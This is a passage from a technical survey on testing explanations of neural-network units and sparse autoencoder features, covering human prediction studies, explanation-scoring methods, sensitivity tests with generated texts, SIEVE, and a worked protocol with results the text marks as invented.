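With natural exemplars, people's predictions were around 80% accurate for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. No network had units that were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, the oldest. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people did not predict the units of the more accurate networks any better. Natural exemplars also led to more accurate predictions than synthetic images for every network on which the researchers tested both.

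They then made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. The reference images stayed the same. People's accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph activates the unit more than 99% of the others do. With synthetic references, it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict in the harder task.

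This is the best experimental evidence that the top exemplars give a poor picture of the rest of a unit's range. One objection is that the less extreme photographs may activate the unit for a different reason, which would make the references irrelevant. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single, smoothly falling one. But two causes can produce a single peak, as in the earlier example of a channel for wheels and printed text, where the two groups of activations overlap heavily. Even if there is a second cause, someone who wants to know what a unit does needs to know about it too.

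Even the original scores are somewhat inflated. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the easy version for two of the networks, but replaced the most-activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which show almost nothing about what activates a unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They could use the least-activating references to rule out one of the two photographs.

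Colin and colleagues argue that this changes which network looks more interpretable. The original accuracies were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, ViT-B/32 comes out ahead, with a gain of about 27 points against 23. However, a higher baseline also leaves less room for improvement. If exemplars let people answer a share *q* of the trials that they would otherwise get wrong, then

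$$q=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

This gives nearly the same result for ResNet-50 (57.5%) and ViT-B/32 (56.9%). The control experiment is good evidence that raw scores are hard to compare, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 has clearer units.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues developed two alternatives to the two-photograph task and applied them to six vision transformers. Two of the transformers were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which people adapt to many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone. DINOv3 came out in 2025, so these results cover a much newer network than the earlier studies did.

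The units were features of sparse autoencoders. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, a heat map for each photograph, and one synthetic image. In the first task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the second, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis included 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

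Scoring a click requires some care, because a random click will often land on an active area if the feature is active almost everywhere. Colin and colleagues first found what share *p* of the pixels in the photograph's heat map had a lower value than the clicked one. They did the same for the heat map's mean value, which gives $p_\mu$, and then calculated

$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] \dfrac12+\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

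For example, in a map with one small active region, the mean activity might be higher than the activity of 80% of the pixels. A click on a pixel more active than 90% of the others then scores 0.75, and a click on one more active than only 40% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average activity always scores 0.5.

| Network | Click score (× 100) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
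|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of one feature, as measured by a language model. All four foundation models did worse on both measures than ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size. Their performance on other tasks didn't explain the gap. Networks did better when their features were active in small, well-defined regions, but this finding is tentative because it comes from only six networks. In the 2023 data, by contrast, units with concentrated activations were not reliably easier to predict.

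DINOv2 had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement, but people were most confident about it, so a study that collected only ratings would have ranked it first.

In the click task, people mark where a feature is active in a photograph already known to activate it, so the task does not test whether they can predict which photographs activate the feature. The feature had also been important for recognising the main object in these photographs, so someone who simply clicks on that object may score well above 0.5, just as people in the occluder experiment reached 60% without references. The fairest baseline would be the score of people who see the new photograph but no exemplars.

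The heat maps only estimate what drives a feature. When Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks using maps from a second method, the order of the networks stayed broadly the same.

### Scoring a name

Researchers usually use exemplars to name a unit. They can test the name by asking someone who has seen only the name to predict the unit's activation on held-out inputs, then scoring how well the predictions match the real values. In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced an automatic version for language models, in which one model writes the explanation and another uses it to predict the unit's activations.

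Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this method to the features of sparse autoencoders for images. For each feature, they do the following:

1. Divide the images into a grid, and have a model write a caption for every piece.
2. Find the ten images with the highest average activation.
3. Give a language model the captions from five of these images, with the feature's activation on each piece as a whole number from 0 to 10. The model proposes what the active pieces have in common.
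4. Give a language model this explanation and the captions from the other five images and five random ones, without the activations. The model predicts an activation for every piece.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

If $t_i$ is the real activation on piece *i* and $p_i$ the prediction, with means $\bar t$ and $\bar p$, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

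Here is how it separates a good name from one that is too broad:

| Piece | Real activation | Prediction from "wheel" | Prediction from "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle wheel | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Car wheel | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Car door | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 0.97 | 0.65 |

The difference comes entirely from the car door, since the two names make identical predictions for wheels, road and sky. The choice of test inputs therefore matters as much here as in the experiments with people. A test with five top images and five random ones usually leaves out the middle of the activation range, where a name based on top examples is most likely to fail.

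A correct name can still get a low score. The simulating model gets captions rather than images, so it can't predict when a feature for fine diagonal stripes activates if the captions mention only "a blue shirt". Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score in a user study, and they acknowledge that the grid size strongly influences the explanations.

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by easier measures, such as how few features are active at once or how accurately it reconstructs the original activations. Chiaburu and colleagues found that these measures correlated neither with each other nor with the new score, so an autoencoder that does well on them may still have features that nobody can name accurately.

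### New texts for old exemplars

A name can also fail because the unit doesn't activate on many inputs that fit it. For AlexNet's butterfly unit, the missed instances could be found using ImageNet's labels, but most language model features have no such labels. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write instances instead.

They collected 15 short texts that activate a feature, ten of them from the top of its range, and marked the words on which it was active. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it for new texts that had the same traits in common and varied about as much. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of ten new texts that activate it. They did not give the model a name for the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently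 because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 were active often enough to supply 15 examples and stayed active when the texts were cut to short excerpts. These features also had an interpretability score, which measures how well a model can predict a feature's activations on other texts from a description of it.

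Most features had high sensitivity, but a good interpretability score did not guarantee it. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability:

- 82, or about 6%, were active on half of the new texts or fewer.
- 23 were active on a fifth or fewer.
- 8 were active on none.

To check whether the failures came from GPT-4.1-mini misunderstanding the examples, annotators compared new texts with a feature's original ones, without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the 24 real activating texts. The samples were small, but this is decent evidence that most failures came from the features rather than from GPT-4.1-mini.

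The zero-sensitivity results for eight features need more caution. For three of them, the generated texts began with the words meant to activate the feature. A language model reads from left to right, so the feature had almost no context at that point, which Tian and colleagues note may explain the result. Ten texts are also a small sample, since a feature that responds to a quarter of such texts would miss all ten about 6% of the time.

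Sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For instance, a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because the autoencoder has a separate feature for algebra. The mathematics feature's exemplars would still all be about mathematics, so a viewer would have no reason to suspect that it misses algebra.

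But a feature with high sensitivity can still have an inaccurate name. If all 15 examples describe white, conical lampshades, the new texts will too, and the feature could have a sensitivity of 1 even if it doesn't activate on any other lamp. A researcher who wants to call it a "lamp" feature has to test it on texts written from the word "lamp".

### New pictures for a name

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* tests names for image units in this way, using generated pictures. The method, called SIEVE, has three stages:

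1. Select. Keep a unit only if the 99th percentile of its activations is well above the median, usually at least ten times as high. Take its top 20 images.
2. Hypothesise. Crop each image to the part with the highest activation, and cluster the crops. For each cluster, use CLIP to pick the two best-matching names from a fixed list.
3. Verify. Generate pictures from each name, run them through the network, and count how many activate the unit more than 99% of the original photographs did. This share is the *activation rate*.

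Neuron 162 of a ResNet-18 received the names "curly dense coat" and "small round whiskers", both drawn from its top-activating images. Generated pictures of the first had an activation rate of 0.98, while those of the second had a rate of only 0.26. Without the generated pictures, the second name would have looked like a second meaning of the unit.

By construction, only 1% of the original photographs exceed the threshold, so even a rate of 0.26 is 26 times the ordinary rate. A picture generated from "whiskers" will often show a dog, and some of those dogs will have curly coats. A rate of 0.98 doesn't prove that the curls matter. If pictures of smooth-haired dogs also had a rate near 0.98, "dog" would be a better name. Each name should therefore be compared with its closest alternatives as well as with a fixed standard.

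For a ResNet-50, SIEVE's names had an average activation rate of 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. This comparison probably favors SIEVE, because SIEVE calculates the average rate, discards every name below it, and then averages the rest. If four names have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.55, and discarding the last two raises it to 0.85 without improving the first two. Without this verification stage, SIEVE's average was 73%. That is a fairer measure of the quality of its proposed names, although selecting units with clear preferences may still give it an advantage.

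Discarding bad names is still useful, since a researcher would rather have no name than a wrong one. But the image generator can also cause a low rate. For a network trained on satellite images, the generated pictures looked quite different from the real ones, and SIEVE's average was 75%, compared with 84% for a similar network trained on ordinary scenes.

### A protocol for one unit

The following protocol combines these tests for channel 20 of the toy network and its 10,000 photographs. All the results in it are invented.

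In advance, the researcher removes near-duplicates, decides to rank photographs by the highest value in the feature map, and sets the crop size from a measured receptive field. Half of the photographs will supply exemplars and the other half test images. For a vision transformer, the researcher would also insert patches one at a time to check which ones drive the activation, as Han and colleagues did.

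The exemplars are collected in three rows of nine photographs. The first row contains the photographs with the highest activations, the second contains photographs from between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the third contains photographs from the lower half.

**The researcher makes two kinds of control.** For a *random set*, the researcher fills the three rows with randomly chosen photographs, cropped at random positions. For a *random direction*, the researcher divides each of the layer's 32 channels by its standard deviation, so that no single channel dominates, then draws a random weight for each channel and adds up the weighted activations at every position. The researcher ranks and crops the photographs by this sum, as for channel 20. Nineteen controls of each kind, plus the real display, make 39 displays.

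Viewers see all 39 displays in a mixed order, without knowing which is which. For each, they write a name precise enough to apply to a new photograph, or answer that the exemplars have nothing in common. They also write down any rival names that fit, such as "spoked wheel", "wheel" and "round outline".

The researcher draws 200 test photographs from channel 20's activation ranking: 50 from the top 1%, 50 from the rest of the top 10%, 50 from between the median and the 90th percentile, and 50 from the lower half. A second group of people, who have seen only the names, predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each photograph. For each random direction, the researcher draws 200 photographs in the same way from that direction's own ranking. Random sets have no ranking, so the researcher tests their names on channel 20. A display without a name scores zero.

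| Display | Viewers gave a name | Average correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 20 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 19 random directions | 14 of 19 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 19 random sets | 3 of 19 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

In this example, viewers' ability to name channel 20 means little, because they also named most of the random directions. Its correlation is better evidence, because if channel 20 were no different from a random direction, it would have only a one in twenty chance of coming first among the twenty. If its correlation had been 0.40, the name would still have predicted the channel better than any name from a random set, but the researcher couldn't have concluded that channel 20 was easier to explain than an arbitrary mixture of channels.

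A researcher can test the name "wheel" for channel 20 by looking for wheels the channel misses and for other things that activate it. For example, someone who hasn't seen the activations might search all 5,000 test photographs and find wheels in 500 of them, 200 with spoked wheels and 300 with solid ones. If 180 of the spoked-wheel photographs but only 120 of the solid-wheel ones activate the channel above its 90th percentile, "spoked wheel" is a better name than "wheel". By definition, 500 of the test photographs exceed that percentile, so 200 of them contain no wheel. The researcher might then look through those 200 and find that 130 show printed text, which hardly appeared in the top nine examples.

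A researcher can test whether a channel depends on the spokes of a bicycle wheel by painting them out of 50 photographs of bicycles, leaving the rims in place. As a control, the researcher paints over an equally large area elsewhere on each bicycle. If the average activation falls from 12 to 4 without the spokes but only to 11 in the control, the channel depends on the spokes. Pictures of fans, spider's webs and umbrellas can then show whether it needs a wheel or only thin lines that meet at a point.

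A unit's name is more useful when reported with figures showing how well it predicts the unit. For channel 20, "spoked wheel" alone would leave out most of what the researcher has found. A fuller entry would state that the channel exceeds its 90th percentile for 90% of spoked wheels and 40% of solid ones, and that about a quarter of the photographs above that level show printed text and no wheel.
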